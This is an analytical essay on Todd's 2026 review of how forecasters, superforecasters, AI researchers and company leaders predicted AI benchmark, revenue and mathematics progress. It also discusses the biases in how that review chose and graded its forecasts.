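Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over the 18 months to October 2026. He used the informal numbers from his March 2025 article, his formal August 2025 forecasts for a panel called LEAP, the other panel members' answers, a large survey of AI researchers, and public statements. LEAP's members include AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

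| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most of the panel | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Todd | 6 hours at the end of 2026 | On track |
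| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, annualized revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Leading AI companies, annualized revenue | Todd | $225 billion at the end of 2026 | Possibly too high |
| Largest AI company, annualized revenue | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
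| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, surveyed December 2024 | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, who was more bullish than most of them. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by the end of 2027, a forecast he called "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the progress in mathematics in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though Todd thought they were only slightly so. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

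Todd gave two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had forecast about halfway between the new trend and the old one. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, when going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He said that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

### How far the result depends on the choices behind it

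The questions in Todd's table favor his conclusion that "almost everyone underestimated AI." Three of the nine rows concern mathematics or competitive programming, where AI advanced fastest, and a breakthrough in reasoning would raise all three results together. Forecasts on some other questions were too high. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark result for 2025, and respondents to the AI Digest survey expected far more public concern about AI than polls found. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. His conclusion is therefore true of hard technical tests and revenue, but much less true of AI's effects on the world.

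Grading forecasts before their deadline also biases the result toward finding underestimates. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time before then, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Both of Todd's clear misses were underestimates that showed up early, while the one forecast he thought might be too high was still open. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is also still open. Cotra's August scoring has the same bias.

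The end date matters less than it might seem. A comparison that stopped in August 2025, when Greenblatt was lengthening his timeline, would have made the bullish forecasts look too fast. But later events can't change the benchmark scores already achieved, and the news just after October pointed the same way. METR published its report on Anthropic twelve days later. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had realized or expected. By mid-November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

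Todd also has a stake in the answer. He writes a newsletter about AGI, and many readers had accused his March 2025 article of uncritically accepting the hype from AI companies, so a finding that the hype was too modest clears him of that charge. But he reports his misses and their causes, and anyone can check the numbers in the table, so his stake is mainly a reason to be careful with the parts that relied on his judgment.

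The verdict on company leaders needed the most judgment. If a milestone predicted in six months takes 18, the forecast was off by a factor of three, which is only "a little" if longer forecasts also miss by a year rather than by more. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code fits Todd's range if it means code merged at Anthropic, but not if it means all code. Musk's forecast of superintelligence in 2025 doesn't fit. A commenter on Todd's original article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, pointed out that Amodei had said two to three years in 2023 and said the same 20 months later. Under the survival formula, a forecaster can consistently keep predicting the same wait, but Amodei would have to give his starting odds to show that he had.

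### Accuracy is a different test

Even after those discounts, the comparison is evidence against the idea that short-timeline forecasters were unusually bad at forecasting this period. In August 2025 most of the panel expected a three-hour time horizon in about 16 months, and it came in about eight, so they underestimated the pace of progress on that measure by a factor of two. Averaged over many measures, progress was 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, a smaller error than the panel's, though in the opposite direction. Critics who count only late predictions miss the panel's error, because milestones rarely come later than expected for forecasters who predict slow progress.

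A forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether the forecaster revised it properly. A panel member who expected three hours by December and saw it in April should have shortened their longer-term timeline, but the original forecast gets the same score whether they did or not. *AI 2027* could have had the best forecast of 2026 and still have moved its medians too far, or for the wrong reasons. Judging a revision requires a forecast from before the news, another from after it, and a statement of how the first should lead to the second. Greenblatt's August steps are the closest to such a statement in these three records, but he wrote them to explain a forecast, not to commit himself to a later one.
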